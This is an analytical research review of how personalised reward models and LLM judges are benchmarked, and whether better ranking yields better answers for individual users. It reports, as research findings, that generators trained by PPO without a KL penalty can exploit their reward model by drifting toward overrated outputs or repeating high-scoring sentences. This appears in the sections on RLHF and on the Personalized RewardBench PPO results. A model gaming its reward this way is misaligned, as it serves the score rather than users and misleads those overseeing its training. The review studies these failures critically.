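A product may have no written profile of a user, only a record of which answers they preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model learns from such a record. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, to read four of a user's past choices and score the answers to a new question.

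Their test takes a case that the model gets right and swaps the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the past pairs, without changing the answers. They keep a swapped history only if every simulated user who fits it would prefer the other answer to the new question. A model that had learned from the labels should change its prediction. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the model does change its prediction.

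The average flip rate was 14.05%. A model that picked at random each time would have changed about half its predictions, so these models mostly kept the same answer regardless of what the user had chosen. But they did use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised Qwen's accuracy on the training questions from 48% to 97%, though Qwen scored only 53% on new questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions appear in the history.

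An instruction to pay attention to the labels changed Qwen's flip rate only slightly on one dataset, from 6.8% to 9.0%, but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

Their remedy is *test-time training*, which changes a small part of the model's weights for each user while the model is in use. For each past pair, the model computes an internal vector for the chosen answer, *k*⁺, and one for the rejected answer, *k*⁻. It then updates a weight matrix *W* by

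$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step and *v* comes from the part of the model that turns its internal state into a reward. Answers that resemble the user's past favourites now tend to score higher, and answers that resemble the rejected ones lower. The past pairs no longer need to be in the prompt, which made scoring about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with the history in the prompt.

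Reversing all the labels swaps *k*⁺ and *k*⁻, so the update keeps its size but changes sign. Suppose answer A leads by 0.3 before the update and the history changes its lead by −0.8. A then ends up behind by 0.5. With all the labels reversed, A leads by 1.1, so the prediction flips. If the history had changed the lead by only 0.2, A would have stayed ahead in both cases. The proof covers a model with one such layer and a history with every label reversed, but the experiment used several layers and often reversed only some of the labels.

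The average flip rate rose to 77.81%. Since the method more or less builds this reversal in, accuracy on new questions is better evidence that it works. For the Qwen model, these were the percentages:

| Simulated users | Past choices in the prompt | Best rival method | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | 53.3 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Four types | 60.5 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
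| Mixtures of ten reward models (PersonalLLM) | 51.1 | 58.2 | 61.3 |

In the second row, the best competing method was putting past choices in the prompt. The gains remain but are modest once there are more than two kinds of user.

Larger models may not share the original problem. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each user from 32 past choices. With these profiles, their fine-tuned reward model averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 53% without them. For one user whose preferences conflicted with the reward model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31% to 76%. Such a gain would be very unlikely if GPT-4 Turbo had not taken into account which answers the user preferred.

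### Four answers, each right for a different request

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models with the preference in the request rather than in a user profile. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model call then produced four new prompts, each describing a situation in which one of the answers would fit best. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

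One task is to explain armed robbery. A short, formal definition fits a request from someone preparing legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation fits a request about a safety workshop for teenagers. A third answer is also informal and written for laypeople, so choosing between it and the chatty one is much harder than ruling out the legal definition.

The test covered 24 combinations of a model and a scoring method. Some LLM judges ranked all four answers at once, and others gave each answer a separate score from 1 to 10:

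| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four correct | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (trained) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, separate scores | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, separate scores | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Zhou and Li stress that even the best model picks the right answer out of four only about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That is no worse than the pairwise result would suggest, because the right answer has to win three comparisons. If it had an independent 70% chance of winning each, it would win all three only 34% of the time.

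The judges' results partly reflect the scoring method. Whole-number scores often tie, and Zhou and Li count ties as errors. This helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored 30% in pairwise comparisons, far below chance. They also shuffle the answers before a judge ranks them, so the new order, as well as the new wording, may change a ranking.

RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0%, exactly what guessing would give, and came close to that in all four subject areas. Pitis and colleagues started from the same reward model, and in their test it chose correctly 86.7% of the time with a criterion and 74.9% with a scenario. The tasks differ, but the 50.0% score looks more like the result of a technical fault than an inability to use context. The researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand but don't report human accuracy, so it is unclear how much higher than 70% a perfect reader could score.

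### Which limits recur

Reward models do worse when they have to infer what matters to the user. This happens with scenarios and profiles in the reversing pairs, past choices in the flip test, and the situations described in RMGAP. The tests differ in their labels and difficulty, so we can't tell from their scores how large the effect is. The 25-point gap in EVALUESTEER is still the cleanest measurement, but it covers only one type of profile.

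Default preferences also tend to persist when instructions contradict them. This happened with both the request for bad ratings and the profiles with minimum scores, but few users would want what those instructions call for. Ghate and colleagues found a preference for wordy and confident answers, which matters more in practice because many people want answers that are short or express uncertainty.

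They also found that reward models tend to put style first when a user's taste in style and the user's values point to different answers. None of the other tests includes such conflicts, so none can confirm or contradict this. Only RMGAP measures whether rankings stay the same after paraphrasing, and the very low flip rate comes from two models with a billion parameters or fewer. The standard scores in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) can't settle these points, because the benchmark leaves the user profile out of the reward model's input by default.

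Training seems to matter more than size. Fine-tuning on reversing pairs improved a 7B model by 11 points on another team's data, and in RMGAP a 235B judge did no better than a trained 8B reward model. But that judge dates from 2025, and no test that gives the reward model a preference to follow includes a frontier model from 2026.

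## Does better ranking for a user lead to better answers for that user?

Users see a single answer, not a reward model's rankings, so a ranking error affects them only if it changes which answer they get.

### How scores turn into answers

In best-of-N sampling, the user gets whichever of N answers the reward model scores highest. With a larger N, there are more good answers to select from, but the highest-scoring answer is also more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

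In RLHF, developers use the scores to train the generator, often with an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). Once the reward model has scored an answer, PPO works as follows:

1. It compares the score with the one that a second network had predicted.
2. If the answer did better than predicted, PPO makes the generator more likely to write those words again. If it did worse, PPO makes them less likely.
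3. PPO limits how far one update can change these probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the score to keep the generator close to its original behaviour. If π is the probability the generator now gives to answer *y*, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training, the generator is trained to increase

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

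With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. Setting β to 0 removes this penalty, so nothing stops the generator from drifting towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes how PPO can then produce a generator that keeps writing nearly identical high-scoring sentences. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that the risk can be greater with a personal reward model, which learns from only a few of one user's choices.

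Suppose a generator writes four answers for the retired farmer, who puts family first and likes short replies. Two reward models score them (all numbers are invented):

| Answer | How much he would like it | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, family first | 9 | **2.0** | 1.4 |
| B: long, family first | 4 | 1.2 | **1.7** |
| C: short, career first | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
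| D: long, career first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each reward model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Model 1 ranks the two worst answers in the wrong order, so the farmer still gets answer A. Model 2 ranks the two best in the wrong order, so he gets answer B. If developers used model 2 for PPO, the generator would learn to write long answers and might soon stop producing short ones.

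Pairwise accuracy therefore can't guarantee good answers. To measure how well it predicts them, researchers need to know what particular users wanted from an answer.

### What the person asking wanted

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) takes this information from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each post has a title, usually a question, and a longer description of what the person wants to know. The generator gets the title and the person's earlier posts, which serve as the user profile, but not the description. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted a personal *rubric* from the description, listing about five points that the answer should cover. Human annotators gave the rubrics for 100 questions an average rating of 4.9 out of 5.

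An LLM judge gives an answer 0, 1 or 2 for each point, and the final score is the average divided by two. An answer with 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on its five points scores 0.5. These are the average scores for three generators, which received the ten most relevant posts from a profile:

| Generator | No profile | Another user's profile | The user's own profile | Own profile and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
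| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The *planner* is a model trained to predict the rubric from the question and the earlier posts. The profile alone helped Gemma a good deal but made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini. The planner helped all three models, though part of its advantage may come from learning what people on Stack Exchange generally want.

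The rubrics mostly list topics to cover and include little about a user's values or preferred style, so LaMP-QA measures a different kind of personal fit from EVALUESTEER. Researchers still use LaMP-QA. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, used it for all its experiments.

### Answers that meet or avoid a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* turns the 2,830 test questions from LaMP-QA into preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash read each question and ten of the user's earlier posts, then wrote both answers with a limit of 100 words. The prompt for the preferred answer listed the points in the rubric as things the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things to avoid.

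Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those that the annotators found unsatisfactory. These are the average ratings, with the preferred answers first:

| Subject | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Personal rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
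| Society and culture | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

Personal fit is the largest difference between the answers in a pair, but the rejected answers were also worse on every general measure in every subject, by 0.27 to 0.67 points. The team nevertheless concludes that the paired answers have similar general quality and differ only in personal fit.

The team's example shows how this can happen. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, so the rejected answer had to leave that out. It recommends changing the research focus and never says whether to tell the supervisor. Most readers would prefer the other answer, regardless of who asked.

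The team also checked whether style alone could reveal which answer was preferred. A simple classifier given only how often an answer used 150 common function words, such as "the", identified the preferred and rejected answers with 61% to 65% accuracy. The team takes this as evidence against a shortcut through style, but it is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger evidence against a shortcut is that rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. (The accuracies before rewording differ from the main results by up to 6.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain why.) The reward models therefore seem to respond mainly to content, but the content of the preferred answers may simply be more helpful in general.

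### Accuracy without a user profile

The team tested 22 reward models. These are the lowest and highest accuracies in each group:

| Group | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trained models that give each answer a score | 48.5–66.6% | 59.0–71.7% | 55.8–75.0% |
| Eleven models that compare the answers in writing | 60.2–72.4% | 66.9–75.9% | 64.1–75.5% |
| Five models built or adapted for personalisation | 48.8–60.0% | 49.3–67.3% | 51.5–67.6% |

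Gemini 3 Flash did best in all three subjects, with an average accuracy of 74.6%. Its accuracy was highest on lifestyle questions, at 75.94%. It had written the answers, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-5.1 averaged 67.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.5%, about the same as InternLM2-7B, a much smaller trained reward model.

Because the team withheld the user profile from the reward models, the main results don't measure how well a prompt can steer them. Each question also belongs to only one user, so the labels never change with the profile. The team attributes the above-chance accuracy to overlap between what the user wanted and what most people would want. If so, most of these scores reflect the models' judgment of what people generally want.

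When the team added the user's earlier posts to the prompt, average accuracy fell. They attribute this to the reward models having been trained only on questions and answers. The model also has to infer what the user wants now from old questions. Using a planner to turn the history into a predicted rubric reversed the drop and often raised accuracy above the level without a profile.

Training on profiles helped less consistently. The team fine-tuned five kinds of reward model with and without a summary of each user's history. With Llama-3.1-8B, the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it raised accuracy in only five. The simplest 3B model without a summary scored 71.2% on lifestyle questions, compared with 57.5% for its 8B counterpart.

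Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the real rubric. The labels are therefore consistent with the rubrics, and the hard part is working out what the user wants. But nobody has shown that a user's old posts contain enough information to do this, so even a perfect reader of the profile might score well below 98%.

### Pairs labelled by real users

The team compared its benchmark with the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). PersonalRewardBench takes its labels from people's own choices. It covers 131 Chatbot Arena users, with 1,338 preference pairs, and 723 PRISM participants, with 16,705 pairs.

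Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five pairs, and only questions that GPT-4o mini considered suitable for personalisation. They then kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This removes many pairs with an obviously better answer, but it also makes the benchmark especially hard for LLM judges.

Their method, SynthesizeMe, writes a persona from a user's past choices:

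1. A language model guesses which of two answers the user chose and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess.
2. It tries different sets of explanations on some of the user's other choices and keeps the set that predicts them best.
3. The language model turns this set into a short description of the user.
4. With the description in the prompt, the method looks for the past choices that are most useful as examples.

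An LLM judge then reads the description and examples before it compares new answers. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Most of the gain came from the examples, since accuracy with descriptions alone was slightly lower than with no personalisation.

A fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B reward model with no information about the user did better still, at 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding SynthesizeMe descriptions raised these figures by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Most of what can be predicted about these users' choices may therefore be taste they share with others. Ryan and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked existing answers, not whether users got better ones.

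### Which benchmark predicts the final answers?

*Personalized RewardBench* tested this by using six trained reward models to guide a very small generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the generator. In the other, each reward model supplied the reward for training the generator with PPO. Qwen2.5-32B then scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any reward model, the generator averaged 0.136.

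| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model also led to the best answers. But the least accurate one came second in both tests, far ahead of models that scored more than ten points higher on the benchmark.

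The team compared the rankings with two main kinds of measure. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives much more weight to the top places. All the figures rest on the same six reward models:

| Benchmark | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO | NDCG, best-of-16 | NDCG, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
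| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The results do not come close to supporting the team's claim that its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a generator. With six models, Spearman's correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the two correlations are 0.26 and 0.37. Leaving out just one model, InternLM2-1.8B, would raise them to 0.70 and 0.90. The high NDCG comes mostly from ranking the best model first, which is enough for a score of 0.67.

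The team replies that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. This makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but the sample is still six reward models.

The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the same rubrics determine both the preferred answer in each of its pairs and the scores of the final answers. PersonalRewardBench has different users and questions and no rubrics, so it would probably predict these scores less well even if it predicted people's preferences better.

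The judge may also be unreliable. It agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but one answer in each pair had been written to avoid the rubric. When Salemi and Zamani used the same judge model on pairs of ordinary answers, it agreed with annotators only 73% of the time. The best-of-16 scores lie within 0.05 of one another, so such errors could affect the comparison.

The PPO results are even harder to interpret because the team set the penalty β to 0. Training with two of the reward models lowered the generator's average score. When trained with Skywork-V2-8B, the generator scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.022 on society and culture. Such erratic results suggest that the generator sometimes learned to exploit the reward model.

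### Comparing answers with a person's own writing

There is some evidence that better reward models lead to better answers for preferences that most people share. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared a range of reward models on a cleaned version of a widely used preference dataset and found that the better ones led to better-aligned language models.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found little sign of this for personal reward models. They used *reward-guided decoding*, which applies the reward while the generator is still writing. At each step, the method takes the likeliest next tokens and chooses the token *v* with the highest value of

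$$\log \pi(v) + \lambda\, r(v)$$

where π is the generator's probability, *r* is the personal reward and λ sets the reward's influence. Suppose "frank" has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.1, while "blunt" has 0.3 and 0.8. With λ at 1, the totals are −0.59 and −0.40, so the generator writes "blunt" although "frank" was likelier.

The team's main test, Pref-LaMP, asks for the title of an academic paper, given its abstract. The author's real title shows what that person actually wrote, so no judge has to imagine their taste. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. These are some results for a generator with 7 billion parameters:

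| Method | Reward model's pairwise accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.5 |
| One reward model for all authors | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE, a personal reward model | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| A variant of LoRE | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| The author's most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in accuracy made no difference to the titles, and one of the most accurate reward models made them worse. Across all methods, accuracy and ROUGE-1 were slightly negatively correlated at every generator size.

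The team also used each reward model to evaluate the titles it had helped to produce. The reward model shared by all authors rated these titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. A reward model's scores are therefore a poor measure of the quality of answers optimised to raise those scores.

In the title test, the rejected title in each pair comes from a different paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. This may explain why the shared reward model ranked titles as well as the best personal one did. The personal reward models also had only about half a billion parameters, and reward-guided decoding makes them score unfinished text, which is harder than comparing complete answers. Best-of-N sampling with a large LLM judge might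 work better.

Putting an author's relevant past examples in the prompt requires no reward model. With generators of 3 billion parameters or more, this method produced titles closer to the author's own than any of the reward models did. With the two smaller generators, it did no better than the best reward models. Rezk and colleagues recommend that developers whose generator is large enough try this simpler method first.

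## What do the two kinds of test measure differently?

Tests of generators and tests of reward models often report their results as percentages, but the percentages describe different abilities:

| | Tests of generators | Tests of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | New text or survey answers | A choice between existing answers, or a score for each |
| Who sets the right answer | A survey, a formula, an LLM judge or the person's own words | The testers or the user, before the test begins |
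| Score of a model that ignores the user | Depends on how many personas its default behaviour fits, but zero on the steerability index | 50%, if users split evenly on every pair |
| Control of confounds | Weak, because values, style and facts can all change at once | Strong, if the two answers differ in only one respect |
| Irrelevant profile text to sift | Often none, sometimes a long conversation | From none to about 200 statements about the user's values |
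| What goes unseen | Errors that the judge or formula misses | What the model would have written itself |

### One user in both tests

Imagine a woman who is religious and likes short answers. She asks how to stop envying her sister. To test a reward model, the testers prepare four answers:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | "Pray for her, and thank God for what you have." | The same advice in five paragraphs |
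| Secular | "Write down what you're proud of, and stop comparing." | The same advice in five paragraphs |

The testers give the reward model the profile of a religious user who prefers short answers, along with two answers to compare. If both answers are short, the comparison tests whether the model takes her faith into account, and if both are religious, it tests whether the model takes her preference for short answers into account. The testers can also pair the long religious answer with the short secular one, so that her values conflict with her style preference. A reward model that passes the first two comparisons but picks the short secular answer in this one can recognise both preferences and is putting style first.

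To test a generator, the testers give it the same profile, of a religious woman who likes short answers, and it writes one reply. Suppose the reply recommends prayer, quotes St Paul and, at 200 words, is too long. The testers can't tell whether the model overlooked her taste for short answers or gave it less weight than her faith. The reply also assumes she is a Christian, which the profile never said, and none of the four prepared answers could have revealed that mistake.

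### The score for ignoring the user

Suppose a model leans secular and ignores every user profile. As a judge, it chooses between a religious and a secular answer 100 times, half of them for religious users and half for secular users. It always picks the secular answer, so it scores 50%. As a generator, it writes for 100 personas, 80 of them secular. Its default text fits those 80, so it scores 80%.

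Now suppose it improves, and gets half of the religious cases right as well:

| | Secular cases right | Religious cases right | Score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that ignores the user | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Generator that ignores the persona | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Improved judge | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 75% | 50% |
| Improved generator | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 50% |

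The last column is the gain over the model's score without a profile, divided by the largest gain it could have made:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The improved judge and the improved generator respond to religious users equally well, although one scores 75% and the other 90%. The steerability index would also identify the generator that ignores its persona, because unchanged answers give an index of zero.

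*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models agree with their own answers, makes a similar correction. It rescales the scores on each test so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, because guessing scores higher on yes/no questions than on multiple choice. For steering, the model's unsteered score is a better baseline than chance, because that score can be far from chance.

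Published results don't always include that baseline. Liu, Diab and Fried scored only texts that came from prompts requesting a stance, so there is no unprompted score to subtract.

Balanced pairs also need to be tested without a profile. In EVALUESTEER, Ghate and colleagues expected reward models to perform at chance in that condition, but they report 42% for the best one, which scored about 75% with the full profile. This may be because more of the profiles conflict with that model's default preferences than match them. If so, the profile improved its accuracy by about 33 points, rather than the 25 that a comparison with chance would suggest.

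### What fixed pairs leave out

Fixed pairs separate values from style because the testers decide what varies, but accuracy also depends on who wrote the answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of LLM judges, took GPT-4o's flawed answers to 200 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them. The questions, correct answers and types of error stayed the same, and an automatic check rated the two sets of errors as equally subtle. All seven judges still did worse on Claude's versions, by 17.8 points on average, though their ranking stayed much the same.

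Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in EVALUESTEER also come from a single model configuration. The benchmark's ranking of reward models is therefore probably more reliable than any particular accuracy figure. Ghate and colleagues also note that the benchmark tests how models choose among fixed alternatives, not open-ended writing.

A reward model could pick the right answer every time in such a test and still write poorly for the same users. The test can't show whether it would rely on stereotypes, write much the same reply for everyone with a given trait, or change something the user wanted left alone. Testers need the model's own text to check for these problems, but they don't always need a judge. Liu, Diab and Fried trained a classifier to distinguish statements written for a persona with a demographic from statements written without one. They first removed phrases that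 would have made the task trivial, such as "As a politically conservative individual". They also measured how varied a set of statements was by using a model trained to recognise contradiction and implication, counting the set as more varied if its statements contradicted one another more often.

Tests with open-ended responses can also measure how a persona affects the rest of the answer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares models' responses to the same tasks with and without a persona. Personas made the responses more expert and more faithful to the proper procedure, but more likely to contain fabrications. All eight models followed instructions less well with a persona. A program checked whether they followed the instructions, so a judge's bias can't explain the decline.

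In PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues found replies that correctly acknowledge a user's preference and then recommend something that violates it. These replies appeared when reminders and similar prompts had made the models notice the preference. A test that only asks a model to pick the suitable option would miss this failure, because the model never has to follow the preference throughout a whole answer.

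Even a generator given only the relevant facts about a user may not write a better answer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gave five models only the user attributes that human annotators had judged relevant to the question. Three annotators then compared each personalised answer with a generic one. They found only marginal benefits, even with recent models, and some open models' answers got worse. By contrast, the best reward models in EVALUESTEER were over 99% accurate when given only the relevant preferences.

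These results are compatible. EVALUESTEER's pairs mostly contrast opposed stances, and it includes only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no errors in the oracle setting. A generic answer, however, may already be good enough for most people. The annotators also agreed only weakly (weighted kappa of 0.31), so the comparison could have missed a small benefit. Still, picking the answer that fits a known preference is clearly much easier than using that preference to improve a decent reply.

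### Judging text written for a user

Open text needs a grader, and LLM judges have known biases, including a preference for long answers and for their own writing. According to *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on people's real conversations, such biases are tolerable if testers have another way to observe what is being judged. In personalisation they usually don't, so the judge's opinion replaces the user's.

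How much this matters depends on what the judge has to work out. Liu, Diab and Fried gave GPT-4 only the requested stance and its opposite, and PrefEval's judge is given the preference the reply must respect. Both judges work in something close to EVALUESTEER's oracle setting. That is a good reason to trust them on the one point they check, as is GPT-4's high agreement with human annotators. But a judge given only the fact that the woman is religious would approve the reply that quotes St Paul, without accounting for her preference for short answers or checking whether she is a Christian.

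A judge with her whole profile could catch both problems. But it would have to find the few relevant facts among about 200 statements, a task at which the best reward models in EVALUESTEER were less than 75% accurate. The judge may therefore share the weakness that the test is supposed to detect in the generator. This is an inference, because Ghate and colleagues tested choices between prepared answers, and nobody appears to have measured how the same weakness affects the grades of generated text.

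Such errors could raise or lower a generator's score. Suppose its replies suit 75 of 100 users, and the judge is right 75% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it approves about 56 of the 75 good replies and 6 of the 25 bad ones, for a score of about 62%. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator about what users want, it approves all 100 replies, including the 25 bad ones. This could easily happen when the same model is both generator and judge.

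*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of personalised text directly. It used 403 purpose-written conversations, averaging about 27 turns, that each end in a request, with one good reply and one containing a deliberate error. In one example, a user who had insisted on meeting online later prefers a mix of online and in-person meetings, but the faulty reply still follows the old requirement. The judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether a reply uses the information about the user properly, too little or too much.

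People recognised 94.4% of the replies that used too little, while the best LLM judge recognised 63.9%. These percentages fit 34 and 23 out of 36 errors, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In the full benchmark, the judges often detected an error but misclassified it, labelling 26.6% of these replies as using too much.

These are the overall results for four of the five judges. The last column is the average of the other two:

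| Judge | Errors recognised | Good replies accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 87.8% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 89.1% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 97.5% | 65% |
| Always answers "too much" | 67.7% | 0% | 34% |

A judge that always answers "too much" recognises more errors than any of these four models, because that label is correct for some errors and acceptable for others, such as using an outdated preference. It also rejects every good reply, so it ranks last on the average. The baseline for the average is 50%, which a judge would score by accepting every reply.

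Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues also highlighted the relevant parts of the conversation, but this helped only slightly. In EVALUESTEER, removing irrelevant statements nearly solved the task. The results probably differ because a judge in *PersEvalBench* that finds the right passage must still work out whether the preference applies to the new request, so shortening a profile would solve only part of the problem.

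Profiles can also contain too little information. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found low and inconsistent agreement between users' real choices and those of an LLM judge given only a persona. The study attributes this partly to overly simple personas. Other people who judged on the users' behalf did about as well as the LLM. When the LLM could report how certain it was, it outperformed those people on the cases where it was most confident. If testers kept only those cases, they would lose the users whose choices are hardest to predict, possibly because those users combine values and tastes in unusual ways.

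*RealCompanion* limits the effect of judge bias in three ways. It uses the same generator in all five conditions, so a judge's preference for that generator's style can't change their ranking. The judge scores all five answers to a question together, in random order. The benchmark also measures, without a judge, how much of the evidence each answer covers.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* had four models from different developers grade the same 200 pairs of responses. Qwen3.5 wrote all the responses and was also one of the judges. With all four judges, personas improved fidelity to procedure by 0.49 to 0.63 points and increased fabrication by 0.02 to 0.20 points, so a judge's preference for its own writing can't explain these effects. But changing judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. The six reward models in EVALUESTEER came from several developers, but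 all leaned secular.

### Do models that judge well also write well?

If a model's skill at judging responses always matched its skill at writing them, testers could run only the fixed-pair tests, which take fewer resources, and infer how well the model writes. Research on this relationship mostly covers factual questions and general instructions, with no user profile.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, study the *generator-validator gap*, where a model writes an answer and then rejects it when asked whether it is correct. They say that even frontier models do this. They also show why some mismatch between the two roles is harmless. For example, if "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct answers to a question, a good validator should accept both, but a generator will usually write the more common term.

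To compare the roles fairly, they ask the model for a wrong answer as well. Let *p_G* be the probability that the model writes answer *y* when asked for a correct answer, *p_G′* the probability that it writes *y* when asked for an incorrect one, and *p_V* the probability that it accepts *y* as correct. For an ideally consistent model,

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot r$$

where *r* is about 1 if the wording is equally common in right and wrong answers. Suppose the model writes "heart attack" with a probability of 0.5 when it should be right and 0.005 when it should be wrong. For "myocardial infarction" the figures are 0.02 and 0.0002. Both ratios are 100, so the model should accept either term with a probability of about 0.99, although it is 25 times as likely to write the first.

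Training three models to follow this relationship raised the correlation between their writing and judging scores by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making them worse judges. The same reasoning might apply to user profiles, though nobody seems to have tested this. A chatbot that usually writes several paragraphs may judge a two-sentence religious reply ideal for the woman and still rarely write one.

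*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured agreement between the writing and judging roles in ten models, using questions from five benchmarks. Even after correction for chance, agreement varied systematically with the model and the type of test, so it makes little sense to speak of a single gap between writing and judging.

A model's judgments can also conflict with its own answers even if it outperforms other models at both answering and judging. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) therefore compared how models ranked in each role. GPT-4o compared 15 models' answers with those of a fixed opponent. The 15 models then judged such comparisons and were scored on how well they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. Models that wrote better answers also tended to judge better, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on difficult, mostly technical instructions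 and 0.84 on more open-ended ones.

However, the team had discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o chose a different answer when the order was swapped, which removed more than half of them. Without this filter, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. The filter is sensible for measuring general quality, but it removes the close calls, where personal taste matters most. GPT-4o's judgments were also the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would rank high in both.

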